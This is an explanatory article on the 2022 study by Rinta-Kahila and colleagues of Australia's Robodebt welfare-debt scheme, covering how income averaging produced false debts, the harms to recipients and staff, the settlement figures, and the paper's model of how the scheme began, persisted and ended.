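# "Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness": the 2022 study of Australia's Robodebt scheme by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues

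## What was Robodebt, and how did it calculate debts?

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to demand money back from people it believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. It launched in 2016 as the Online Compliance Intervention. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guidance page for Services Australia staff, lists three other names the scheme has had. According to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024), the government raised debts against 433,000 people, about 2% of Australian adults.

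*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2022), a well-known paper in information systems research, uses the scheme to study how an automated government programme can end up damaging the public it serves. The field calls such programmes algorithmic decision-making (ADM). *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2023), a teaching case, defines ADM as handing decisions that people used to make, and often the authority to make them, to an automated system. The definition covers both software that follows fixed rules and artificial intelligence. Robodebt followed fairly simple fixed rules, which failed because of the way Australia calculates benefits.

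### The fortnightly income test

Centrelink, then a unit of the Department of Human Services, pays social security benefits to unemployed people, students and others. Recipients report their earnings every two weeks, and Centrelink reduces their payment for that fortnight if they earn more than a threshold. As Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn was responsible for investigating complaints about federal agencies. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), he explains that, by law, entitlement in any fortnight depends on what the person earned, derived or received in that fortnight. Someone who works from July to December and is jobless from January can therefore have a decent annual income and still qualify for the full benefit in every fortnight out of work. Income tax is based on annual income, and each employer had to tell the tax office only the total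 it paid a worker for the year.

By 2014 the department had many cases in which the two sets of records disagreed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, traces the proposal to a pool of 866,857 such cases from three financial years that nobody had followed up. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, an article presenting the paper's findings to a general audience, repeats an estimate that more than 860,000 recipients owed an average of A$1,400 each. The estimate appears to describe the same pool. If so, it counts many people as debtors even though nobody had checked their records.

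The expected savings were large, but the published figures vary. In November 2014 a senior manager guessed in an email that savings would approach A$1 billion over four years. According to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages* (2023), the 2015 budget gave the department A$204.9 million over five years to detect fraud and non-compliance. With improvements at other agencies, the government expected net savings of A$1.5 billion over four years. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party, gives A$1.7 billion over five years, and the University of Queensland article gives A$2.3 billion. These figures may be compatible, since the stated periods differ, not every source gives one, and only the A$1.5 billion is explicitly net of costs.

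### From a lead to a debt

Before Robodebt, the department had been comparing employer-reported wages in tax records with Centrelink declarations since 2004. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies each year, ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the real fortnightly earnings into a debt calculator. Guidelines let officers spread an annual figure over the period only when "every possible means" of finding the actual income had failed, and warned that the result might be wrong. Rinta-Kahila writes in the University of Queensland article that caseworkers treated a match as raw data that still needed checking. In 2009–10, they found no debt in about a quarter of the matches they checked.

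Under the new scheme the department planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 alone. Glenn documents the version in use from July 2016 to January 2017, which worked like this:

1. Centrelink sent the tax office the names, birth dates and addresses of people who had received income support in a given year. The tax office sent back the wages that employers had reported for those it could identify.
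2. Software cleaned the data, compared the wages with the earnings each person had declared to Centrelink, and selected cases in which the gap exceeded a minimum.
3. A letter went out, through the government's myGov website or to the person's last known address. It gave the recipient 21 days to go online and "confirm" the income information. Until 20 January 2017 it carried no telephone number.
4. The recipient could type in earnings fortnight by fortnight, accept the tax office's figure, or do nothing. After a reminder, the software filled any fortnights still blank with averaged income.
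5. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, subtracted the result from what Centrelink had paid, and issued a debt notice for the difference. It added a 10% recovery fee automatically if the person had not responded, or had reported no personal reason for misdeclaring income.
6. Recovery began. Centrelink could withhold up to 15% of a current recipient's payments. With former recipients it generally tried to negotiate a repayment plan first, and if the debt stayed unpaid it could take tax refunds, recover money from wages or bank accounts, or pass the debt to a private collector.

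The details of debt recovery come from *Data matching*, a chapter of a 2017 Australian Senate committee report. The chapter also names the two private debt collectors, Dun and Bradstreet and Probe Group.

When it found a mismatch, Centrelink no longer used its powers to get records from employers, so in practice the person who received the letter had to show whether a debt existed. Some letters concerned jobs from six years earlier, although the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Confirming a correct figure could also produce a debt the person did not owe. One man in Glenn's case studies, a casual security guard, accepted the tax office's annual figure online because it was correct. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which fell to zero once he supplied further details of his earnings.

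### How averaging produces a false debt

Income averaging means dividing a person's total income evenly over a number of fortnights and treating the result as what they earned in each. In a simplified example with invented benefit rates, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. They then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight.

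The person's annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight when spread over all 26 fortnights, including those in which they earned nothing. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by 0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510, leaving a benefit of A$40.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
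| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$40 |
| Inferred overpayment | none | A$510 |

Over 13 fortnights, the inferred overpayment is A$6,630. The true debt is zero because the person declared everything correctly and received the amount the law allowed.

If someone earned the same A$26,000 in equal amounts of A$1,000 a fortnight, declared it and received A$40 each time, the average would match their actual income and no false debt would appear. Averaging therefore did little harm to people with regular hours, but it worked badly for casual workers and for anyone who moved on and off benefit within a year. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the later royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially at risk because the tax year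 and the academic year do not coincide.

The error sometimes favours the recipient. Under the simplified rule, the benefit stays at A$550 until earnings reach A$150, then declines steadily to zero at about A$1,067. For someone on benefit all year, variations in earnings within this declining range cancel out. Overstated debts come from fortnights with earnings above A$1,067. The benefit cannot fall below zero in those fortnights, but averaging moves the excess earnings into fortnights with lower earnings and reduces the calculated benefit there too. Near the A$150 threshold, averaging understates the debt. A recipient who hides earnings of A$300 in one fortnight and earns nothing in the next has received A$90 too much, but the average is A$150 and the calculated debt is nil. Glenn likewise found that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others.

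The result also depended heavily on the period over which the software averaged income. Many accounts, including the Parliament of Australia chapter, describe a division by 26. Glenn describes the method in more detail, saying that the software used the period of employment reported by the employer, which was not always the full year. In the example above, the person would have had no debt if the employer had reported only the 13 fortnights worked. But employers did not have to report dates, and 49.1% of the records that the tax office passed on in 2016 showed a full year's employment. Even accurate start and end dates did not always prevent errors, since a student who worked two weeks in every holiday could appear to have held one long job.

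One woman in Glenn's report left an employer in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for all of 2010–11. Her debt notice, which also counted wages from a second employer, was for A$5,874.53. Centrelink had confirmed her leaving date with the first employer by phone or letter in December 2010, and the note was still on her file in 2016. A debt collector demanded the full sum before a manual reassessment cut the debt to zero in January 2017.

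The department told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts averaging would overstate and how many it would understate. But a planning memo from December 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission cites, recorded that debts rose by 13.06% under "income smoothing", an early name for averaging. This gave the department an indication that averaging would raise debts overall, though not of which debts would be wrong. A month before the memo, a policy official in the separate Department of Social Services had advised colleagues that averaging was not consistent with the law, which requires employment income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight.

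### Employer names and the "20% error rate"

Besides averaging income, the software could create false debts by counting the same wages twice. It compared employers' names and could ignore trivial differences such as a missing "Pty Ltd" (the Australian equivalent of "Ltd"). But if a recipient had told Centrelink about a job at "Maccas" and the tax record gave the company's proper name, McDonald's, the software could treat them as two jobs. Before 2016 a compliance officer would have caught this by looking up the business number or asking the person. Witnesses told the Senate committee that the calculation also sometimes included money that should not have counted as income, such as uniform and meal allowances.

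Public argument over accuracy focused on the roughly 20% of people who explained the discrepancy after a first letter and owed nothing. Journalists called this an error rate. The department replied that it had only asked a question, and Glenn agreed, noting that the manual process had cleared a similar share. But the two processes treated the remaining people differently. Under the old process, an officer looked for their actual earnings. Under Robodebt, the software averaged the income of those who had accepted the annual figure, missed the letter or could not find old payslips. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, told the Parliament of Australia committee that nobody knew how many of the resulting debts were wrong.

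People wrote Robodebt's rules, and the calculation was fixed arithmetic that anyone could have done on paper. It did not involve machine learning, in which software infers its rules statistically from large amounts of data. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that this simplicity made the harm entirely predictable. The Mandarin reports evidence that the department considered a machine-learning version in 2017, when complaints were already increasing.

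### The pilot and the rollout

Accounts differ on how much the department tested the scheme first. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write in their teaching case that nobody tested or piloted the system properly, and the University of Queensland article describes "little testing or piloting". There was a pilot, however, which Services Australia says began in early 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says it began after a Cabinet committee approved the proposal in March.

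Glenn describes two stages, with 1,000 people in the first and 1,600 in the second. Staff calculated the debts, either before or during a telephone call with the recipient. Just under 70% of the cases ended in a debt, averaging A$2,546, and half of the recipients who made contact chose to proceed with the tax office's figures. From July 2015, an interim phase applied the new approach to 100,000 more cases, and officers again calculated the debts by hand. The online system did not receive its first cases, about 1,000, until July 2016, and general release followed in September.

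The department had piloted the letters and the averaging with trained staff on the telephone, but had given the website a short trial at most. Glenn thought this difference was important. Everyone who responded in the interim phase had spoken to an officer who could listen, explain and enter the figures. Those 100,000 cases were also the riskier ones, so later batches may have included a larger share of people who owed nothing. This evidence supports the teaching case's criticism as long as it keeps the word "properly", since the department did do some testing.

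The scheme ended after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Later that year, the Federal Court confirmed that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

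## What did the paper study, and what harms did it find?

The paper's five authors work in information systems and management. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Ida Someh, Nicole Gillespie and Marta Indulska were at the University of Queensland's business school, and Shirley Gregor was at the Australian National University. Rinta-Kahila studies how organisations introduce and retire computer systems, and Gillespie studies how trust in organisations grows and recovers. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published the paper online on 8 September 2021, three months after a judge approved a settlement between the government and the people it had pursued.

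Researchers had already warned that algorithmic decision-making (ADM) could have bad side effects, such as widespread discrimination, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write in their abstract that empirical work had "not sufficiently examined the destructive effects of governmental ADM". Clarke and colleagues list several earlier publications on Robodebt, from 2020 and 2021, mostly about welfare policy, administrative law and the accountability of automated government decisions. Research still lacked an account, drawn from a real programme, of how government ADM comes to do serious damage and why it continues.

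### System destructiveness

Information systems scholars Frank Land and Richard Baskerville wrote about destructive computer systems in an early paper, *Socially self-destructing Systems* (2004). They held that a destructive system either breaks apart internally or threatens to break apart its environment. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues focus mainly on damage to a system's environment. They call Robodebt "socially destructive" and use "system destructiveness" to mean the severe social harm that an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) programme can do.

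A software fault, by contrast, is a failure to do what the software's designers intended. Robodebt's designers intended it to average people's income, so it would have sent out false debts even without bugs. It also counted wages twice when an employer's name appeared in two versions. That was closer to an ordinary fault, but fixing it would not have stopped the averaging.

Robodebt went live and brought in money, unlike the usual failed project, where an organisation bears most of the loss from a system that arrives late, costs too much or never works. According to the teaching case by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the department reported collecting about A$865 million by the end of 2018. Measured by revenue, the scheme looked like a success for more than two years, while much of the harm fell on people outside the agency who had no say in its design.

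"Unintended consequences" is a much broader term that includes mild and even welcome effects. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues treat destruction as the extreme case. For example, a confusing online form is an unintended consequence of moving a service to the web. It becomes part of something destructive when it is the main way to dispute a debt that may be false, and the agency will take the money from the person's benefit if they give up. Deciding which cases are extreme enough to call destructive takes judgement, but Robodebt is clearly one of them.

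The word "unintended" fits the distress better than it fits the excessive debts. Nothing suggests that officials wanted to cause distress, but the department's 2014 planning memo had given them reason to expect that some debts would be too high.

### The design of the study

The paper is a case study of Robodebt from its beginnings, through the years the government kept it going, to its loss of legitimacy. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interpret the events using systems thinking, which explains an outcome by how the parts of a whole affect one another, and research on organisational limits, which covers the constraints on what an organisation and its staff can do or notice. The authors combine the two into a model, a set of mechanisms they consider general enough to help people investigate other algorithmic decision-making programmes.

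The same five authors also wrote a teaching case on Robodebt, which shows the kind of evidence available to them. It relies on public documents: the Ombudsman's 2017 report and a 2019 follow-up, the report of the 2017 Senate inquiry and submissions to it, legal commentary, and news coverage. Its quotes from recipients and staff come from two of the submissions, one from the Community and Public Sector Union and one from #NotMyDebt, an online campaign that helped people challenge their debts.

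These documents are good evidence of what happened and of what officials had heard by 2017, but weaker evidence of how common each harm was. The people who had suffered most had the strongest reason to write to a campaign, and both the union and the campaign were critics of the scheme. The paper also came out before the government established a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, in 2022, so it could not include the evidence that the commission later collected.

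A single case can show how a programme turned destructive, but not how often government algorithmic decision-making (ADM) does so, and it is hard to tell from one case which feature mattered most. In an Australian National University article about the study, Gregor mentions a New Zealand child protection agency where using an algorithm gave better outcomes, on balance, than not using one. Staff there could override it case by case. This suggests that ADM need not do the kind of damage Robodebt did, though the two programmes differed in many ways besides the override.

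### What happened to recipients

According to the abstract, both citizens and the welfare agency's staff suffered "severe distress". The teaching case and the two university articles give more detail.

The harm to citizens began with debts that were inflated or entirely false. In the University of Queensland article, Rinta-Kahila calls the sums "pure speculation by the system" and compares the collection process to extortion, because people were frightened into accepting debts and paying them. "Pure speculation" is a fair description for casual workers but goes too far for people on a steady wage.

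To dispute a debt, people had to find old payslips or bank statements. Some letters went to old addresses. Those that arrived did not explain the averaging, warn that the result might be wrong, or tell people they could ask for more time or for a compliance officer's help. When people called Centrelink for help, staff often sent them back to the website, as they had been instructed to do. #NotMyDebt told the Senate inquiry about long waits on hold, conflicting advice and poor explanations of how to seek a review or an appeal.

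Gregor groups these problems under three changes: less human oversight, a reversed onus of proof, and compulsory self-service. Each made the others worse. With no officer checking the debt, the recipient had to find the error and work out how to report it through a website. The University of Queensland article describes the website as complex and especially hard to use for people with limited access to technology.

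People with irregular incomes and many past employers fared worst. They were the most exposed to false debts and needed the most paperwork to disprove them. Someone who had held five casual jobs in a year needed five sets of payslips, so the people with the best grounds for a challenge were often the least likely to complete one. Per Capita (2023), an Australian think tank, later drew a related lesson from the scheme, urging policymakers to consider how different kinds of disadvantage combine.

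The stress grew when Centrelink began to recover the money, and for some recipients it became a mental, social or financial crisis. They reported depression, anxiety, fear and suicidal thoughts. The teaching case quotes a student who had not relied on Centrelink for a long time and who already lived with anxiety and depression. The debt came around Christmas. Before finding out that the problem was widespread, the student "felt so alone" that they were "contemplating suicide", and they reported getting worse afterwards.

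This testimony shows that the scheme contributed to at least one such crisis, and that Parliament was told so in 2017. It does not show how many recipients felt the same way, or how much of the student's distress came from the debt rather than an existing illness. The student's isolation also points to a harm that the size of a debt does not measure. Each letter presented the discrepancy as a matter between one person and the government, and recipients could not know that thousands of others had received the same letter for the same reason.

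### What happened inside the agency

The scheme was meant to save labour, but people who could not use the website or understand their debt phoned Centrelink or visited its offices, in numbers the agency had not prepared for. The instruction to redirect them did little to help, because staff still had to deal with each person first.

Staff also could not always explain how the software had calculated a debt, or say whether the debt was real. One customer service officer told the union that they had known nothing about the scheme until they saw it on television and complaints started coming in.

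Staff morale fell. The union warned that customer aggression and the resulting stress were affecting employees' health and safety, and wrote that "many staff" had left because they could not handle the stress. The teaching case doesn't include a count of these resignations. The evidence of aggression is firmer, because Centrelink itself began offering staff training in how to deal with it. Workers also came close to striking before management negotiated a settlement with them.

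The harm to staff and the harm to recipients made each other worse. Distressed people called in large numbers and overloaded the staff, who then gave worse help, which left callers more distressed. Systems thinking is meant to reveal this sort of connection. Someone who looked only at the software would have missed it, as would someone who counted only the compliance officers' hours that automation saved, because part of the work had moved to the telephone lines. Centrelink later hired temporary helpline staff and paid for more training, which used up some of the savings.

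### What it cost the government

The University of Queensland article concludes that the scheme brought "no financial gain and significant costs". Clarke and colleagues cite a 2019 report that the scheme had cost A$600 million to recoup A$785 million, a net gain of A$185 million before refunds. The refunds alone came to several times that amount.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also say that the scheme badly damaged Centrelink's reputation and eroded public trust in the government's ability to run social services. They offer no survey from before and after, so the claim rests on the public reaction and later statements by senior figures. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports that Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in parliament in 2020 for any "hurt or harm", while defending the "difficult job" of recovering welfare debts. In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court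 called the programme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security.

### Making sense of the figures

Published totals for Robodebt differ widely, even between the two universities' articles about the same study, mostly because the totals measure different things. The academic blog Progress in Political Economy, one of the sources below, breaks down the settlement.

| Amount | People | What it measures | Source |
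|---|---|---|---|
| A$1.73 billion | 433,000 | Debts that the government raised unlawfully | University of Queensland |
| A$751 million | 381,000 | The part of those debts that it collected | University of Queensland |
| A$2 billion | 700,000 | Debt notices sent to current and former recipients | Australian National University |
| A$865 million | not given | Money the department reported collecting by the end of 2018 | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues |
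| A$1.2 billion | not given | Earlier value of the class-action settlement | Australian National University |
| More than A$1.8 billion | not given | Value of the settlement after court approval in June 2021 | Progress in Political Economy |

The figures of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts and A$751 million collected come from the court proceedings and are the best guide to the wrong the government had to put right. They imply an average unlawful debt of about A$4,000. People who had paid something had paid about A$1,970 on average. Some 52,000 people had paid nothing, and roughly A$980 million was still uncollected.

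The Australian National University's total of 700,000 people is larger, probably because it is not limited to unlawful debts, though the article does not show how the figure was calculated. Some notices under the scheme were based on real payslips, and those debts could be valid. Clarke and colleagues write of effects on more than a million clients, which is plausible if that number includes people who received a first letter but never a debt.

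The department had collected A$865 million by 2018, but the court's later figure was A$751 million. Again, the most likely reason is that the department counted everything the scheme brought in, while the court counted only the money taken unlawfully. The A$785 million in the 2019 report is harder to explain. It is lower than the department's figure even though it was published later, and it may cover a different period or set of debts.

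The two settlement values come from different dates. The earlier one, as reported in Progress in Political Economy, was A$1.23 billion, made up of A$721 million in refunds to 373,000 people, A$112 million in compensation and A$398 million in cancelled debts. By the time the Federal Court approved the settlement on 11 June 2021, its value had passed A$1.8 billion. This again included A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts, but the amount was described as interest rather than compensation.

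The blog does not itemise the rest of the higher figure, but the court's totals suggest that the government refunded the A$751 million it had collected and cancelled the A$980 million it had not collected. Adding A$112 million brings the total to A$1.84 billion. On this reading, refunds grew by A$30 million between the two dates, and nearly all of the increase came from cancelled debts, which rose from A$398 million to about A$980 million.

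The teaching case describes the settlement as an A$1.8 billion "payment", which is misleading if the reconstruction is right. The government would have paid about A$863 million in cash and agreed to stop demanding the rest. Most of the cash returned the recipients' own money. The additional A$112 million would come to about A$294 each if shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid. These sums exclude the administrative cost of recalculating the debts.

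## How does the paper explain the start, survival and end of the scheme?

Critics had publicly described the flaw in averaging by early 2017, but the government kept the scheme going until late 2019. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues try to explain this delay as well as the scheme's origins. In their three-phase model, a government initiates a destructive programme, sustains it despite the damage, and has to give it up once the programme has lost its legal and public standing, a process they call delegitimisation. Their teaching case and the two university articles describe the pressures in each phase.

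### Limits and feedback

The University of Queensland article gives several examples of organisational limits. One technical limit was that no software could work out fortnightly earnings from the tax office's annual totals. A managerial limit was the instruction to send callers back to the website, which kept staff from looking into a case even when something seemed wrong. The political limits affected what senior people were able or willing to consider. A minister who has promised to catch welfare cheats, for instance, has a reason to see a long list of discrepancies as evidence of widespread cheating.

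Systems thinking looks at how such limits interact. The technical limit was old. According to Progress in Political Economy, data matching with the tax office dates back to 1991 and became more automated from 2011. The limit became far more dangerous when the department removed the officers' checks, partly to deliver the savings the government wanted.

Systems thinkers also study feedback, in which the results of a process change the process. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off when a room gets too warm. Complaints, appeals and warnings from staff can correct a welfare agency in a similar way. Robodebt produced all three in large numbers, and much of the paper's account is about why they did not stop the averaging.

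### How the scheme began

The government treated mismatched records as a sign of fraud. Don Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, writes in his post *Robodebt: When automation fails* that Tony Abbott became prime minister in 2013 after pledging to cut spending by recovering fraudulent or overpaid benefits. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) quotes Scott Morrison, then the new Minister for Social Services, saying in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The next month, officials sent the essential features of the scheme to Morrison and to Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services. The same parties had governed since 2013 and the plan was more than a year old by 2016, so the teaching case is misleading when it says that a "newly elected government" began the crackdown that year.

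Mismatches often had innocent causes. But if officials assume that a mismatch is probably a lie, making the recipient prove otherwise seems reasonable to them, and checking the case first seems like a waste of money.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" to describe how decision-makers concentrated on financial targets and lost sight of the agency's main purpose. The best evidence for it is the project's risk management plan, which listed only a shortage of resources and left out service delivery, the experience of recipients and damage to the agency's reputation. Centrelink's own staff gave warnings, as did the Australian Council of Social Service, which said that aggressive automated recovery "could lead to significant hardship for vulnerable people". The University of Queensland article attributes the failure to respond to an "inability or unwillingness" to evaluate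 the programme critically, which leaves open how much the decision-makers understood.

The department also designed the scheme without much outside help. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues list the tax office, legal experts, public sector unions and the Digital Transformation Agency, a federal body for government technology, among those it largely excluded. The agency said it had been "locked out". The tax office supplied the wage data, but its staff could also have explained that employers' start and end dates were often unreliable. The unions could have predicted the pressure on the telephone lines.

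Glenn made a milder criticism in his 2017 report as Acting Ombudsman, finding that the department had not consulted all the relevant outside groups. As evidence, he cited the confused public statements that some of them later made about the scheme. These statements show that outsiders did not understand Robodebt, but not that consulting them would have changed it. The absence of lawyers cannot explain everything either, because a policy official had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

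Clarke and colleagues argue more generally that the sponsors of a computer system tend to listen to people who can make it fail and overlook the other people it affects. Welfare recipients could do little to stop Robodebt at the planning stage.

### Three limits on human agency

The three changes Gregor describes each removed a chance to catch a false debt. The Australian National University article presents them as limits on human agency, people's ability to judge a situation and act on it.

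Minimal human oversight let the department handle far more cases, because officers no longer checked them manually. Daly writes in *Artificial Administration in Action* that the number rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. The 783,000 interventions planned for 2016–17 average about 15,000 a week, so Daly's figure may describe a busy period. Thousands of errors that officers would once have caught now went out uncorrected.

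Centrelink reversed the onus of proof. It still had a legal duty to establish that a debt existed before asking for the money, but it left that work to people who could not compel an employer to hand over payroll records, although the agency could.

Moynihan points out that the department's system also counted a recipient's failure to reply as confirmation that the overpayment was real. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could therefore end up with a debt that looked, in the records, much like one they had accepted. This made the department's data a poor guide to how often the software was wrong.

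**Enforced self-service.** Clarke and colleagues use the term "customer work" for the unpaid data entry that organisations pass to the people they serve. Telephone calls had let officers clear up individual cases. They also helped the agency learn, since an officer who hears the same complaint from dozens of callers may realise that the process is at fault. A web form records each person's answers separately, so someone has to look for the pattern across them.

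### Why the government kept it going

The scheme was already controversial in January 2017, when Human Services Minister Alan Tudge defended it, saying, "The system is working, and we will continue with that system." Centrelink promised improvements but did not at first say what they were. By 2018, according to Clarke and colleagues, the government had announced an expansion.

The authors attribute the scheme's persistence to economic and political incentives and to path dependence, in which earlier decisions make it increasingly hard to change course. Robodebt was bringing in revenue, and the budget that The Mandarin says Morrison was responsible for steering through parliament had counted on large savings. Ending the scheme would have left a gap in the budget and embarrassed ministers who had promised to be tough on welfare fraud.

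The University of Queensland article gives less detail on how path dependence worked, but the way the debts accumulated may explain it. If the government had admitted in early 2017 that averaging was invalid, it would have cast doubt on every debt calculated that way. Each month that ministers waited added more of these debts, which increased the amount the government would have to refund if it admitted the error. This account fits the events, although public documents cannot show what ministers were thinking.

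#### How complaints failed to correct the system

People complained through several channels, but none of their complaints ended the averaging. Staff had raised concerns before the launch, but the Community and Public Sector Union said nobody acknowledged the problems until they became public.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviewed government decisions. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that it consistently ruled in recipients' favour. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled against the scheme five times. He later wrote that Centrelink accepted the tribunal's decision in each case but did not apply the reasoning to people who had not appealed.

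*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a paper on how people challenge algorithmic decisions, uses Robodebt to illustrate this weakness. The right to contest a debt helped some individuals, but the system went on raising debts against thousands of others, many of whom never challenged them. Such appeals may even help a bad programme survive, because the people best able to prove it wrong have their own debts cancelled and then have less reason to keep fighting.

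The teaching case suggests that the authorities also acted against critics, but its two examples are less clear than it implies. Carney lost his tribunal position in September 2017. The teaching case calls this a dismissal but offers no evidence that his rulings were the reason. The articles by Carney that it cites date from 2019, too late to have been the cause. In the second example, after a blogger criticised her debt notice online, Centrelink gave her private social security information to another writer, who published a rebuttal. The privacy commissioner made inquiries, and the government was cleared of a breach in 2018. Even so, the disclosure could have discouraged other recipients from speaking out.

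Two official inquiries examined the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman recommended significant changes but took no position on whether Centrelink could lawfully make recipients show that they owed nothing. The Senate committee thought there might be "no basis in law" for this requirement. It called on the government to suspend the scheme immediately until it had resolved this and other basic problems.

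The government followed the Ombudsman's approach. Between April 2017 and October 2018, the department introduced two revised versions of the system. New letters explained that the estimate used averaged income and that people who did not make contact would end up with a debt. The department also added explanations and alerts to the online portal, improved its staff guidelines and consulted welfare organisations. These changes made a false debt easier to understand and perhaps easier to challenge, but the software still averaged income and recipients still had to prove its estimates wrong.

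In April 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, reviewed how well the department had carried out his office's recommendations and found "significant progress". Those recommendations had not required the department to abandon averaging. Clarke and colleagues summarise five lessons that a senior executive in the Ombudsman's office drew from the scheme in 2017. The lessons were better digital design, transparency, user support, outside perspectives, and guidance and oversight, but an agency could improve in all five areas and still use an unlawful calculation.

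### How it ended

Delegitimisation began while the scheme was still expanding. The #NotMyDebt campaign gathered recipients' accounts, so the Senate committee received a body of evidence rather than scattered complaints. A 2017 case study by Miller, which Clarke and colleagues cite, found that journalists, community activists, lawyers, professional bodies and academics were already working on the issue.

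Public pressure helped bring about the inquiries and the clearer letters, but it took legal action to end the scheme. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued the government on behalf of one recipient, arguing that her debt was unlawful. That September a private law firm announced a class action for a much larger group.

The Federal Court decided the individual case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and made its orders on 27 November 2019 with the government's agreement. Murray and colleagues identify the court correctly, but the teaching case calls it a "state court".

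Like each tribunal decision, the orders concerned one person's debt. But the department could not easily treat the case as a one-off, because the Federal Court's declaration was public, came from a court with authority to settle the law, and rested on a flaw that many other debts shared. The department announced that it would freeze automated debt collection, take back the burden of proof and review all the debts the system had raised.

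*Conceptualising Contestability* emphasises the class action and notes that the government admitted the scheme was unlawful only after the action had begun. The timing alone doesn't show how much difference the action made, because in the same month as the law firm's announcement, the Solicitor-General advised that averaging was legally unsound. The plaintiffs considered the department's concessions inadequate and carried on until the government settled.

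Rinta-Kahila and colleagues ask readers of the teaching case why an effective response took so long. Cost was probably one reason, since few people on low incomes would pay for a Federal Court case over a debt of a few thousand dollars. Victoria Legal Aid could bring a case in the public interest, and a class action let many people share the expense.

### What the authors recommend

The authors' advice appears in the paper's abstract and in the two university articles. Most of it corresponds to a particular failure in the Robodebt case.

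| Advice | What it would have interrupted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test the algorithm's accuracy before release and regularly afterwards | Averaging, and the matching of incompatible records | University of Queensland |
| Analyse the risks thoroughly | A risk plan that covered only a shortage of resources | Australian National University |
| Set up robust governance | Tunnel vision and the exclusion of outside experts | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues |
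| Test online services with users | Self-service through a confusing website | Australian National University |
| Use technology to support expert staff, and train them in algorithms and ethics | Minimal human oversight | University of Queensland |
| Pay attention to negative feedback | The practice of settling complaints one at a time | University of Queensland |

Testing would have achieved little without better governance, because someone needed both the authority and the duty to stop the programme if it failed. The department's 2014 planning memo had already shown that averaging raised debts, but the project went ahead.

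The advice is less useful on the reversed onus of proof and on political incentives. Gregor observes that reversing the onus is a particular problem when people cannot get the evidence. The law already provided the remedy in this case, since it required Centrelink to establish a debt before recovering it. On incentives, the advice is mostly for managers, who cannot withdraw a minister's campaign promise.

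*Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI*, the editorial for the journal issue in which the paper appeared, warns against limiting human oversight to unusual results, because reviewers may miss a fault that affects many or all decisions. Robodebt had such a fault, so an officer who reviewed only the most unusual debts would have missed thousands of ordinary-looking ones that came from the same bad method.

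Supporting staff instead of replacing them would have made the scheme slower or more expensive. At the old rate of about 20,000 investigations a year, the interventions planned for 2016–17 would have taken 39 years, though better tools could have shortened this. In the interim phase, which lasted about a year, officers calculated the debts in 100,000 cases, though they too used averaging. Even at that rate, the planned interventions would have taken nearly eight years. To keep its officers in charge, the department would have had to send far fewer letters or hire many more people. Either choice would have reduced the savings that had made the scheme attractive to the government.

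## How has the paper been received, and does its explanation hold up?

According to the Australian National University, the paper won the 2023 Stafford Beer Medal for the best paper in the European Journal of Information Systems. It was also one of five winners of that year's best publication award from the Senior Scholars of the Association for Information Systems, an international academic body. Rinta-Kahila's staff profile at the University of Queensland lists both awards. By April 2026, the citation database Scopus listed 87 works citing the paper. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had also turned their research into the 2023 teaching case.

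Some later publications cite this research only briefly. Clarke and colleagues give the paper one sentence in a literature review, where they note that its authors finished it in mid-2021, before the "conclusive court-case" and the royal commission. They are right about the commission, but the Federal Court had already ruled against averaging in November 2019. Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites only the teaching case, in a footnote on flawed implementation, and his argument does not depend on it. The editors of the journal issue containing the paper use it more substantially.

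### The editorial and the question of AI

The issue was about the "dark side" of artificial intelligence. Its editorial, *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI*, goes through eight principles for responsible AI and refers to the Robodebt study under three of them.

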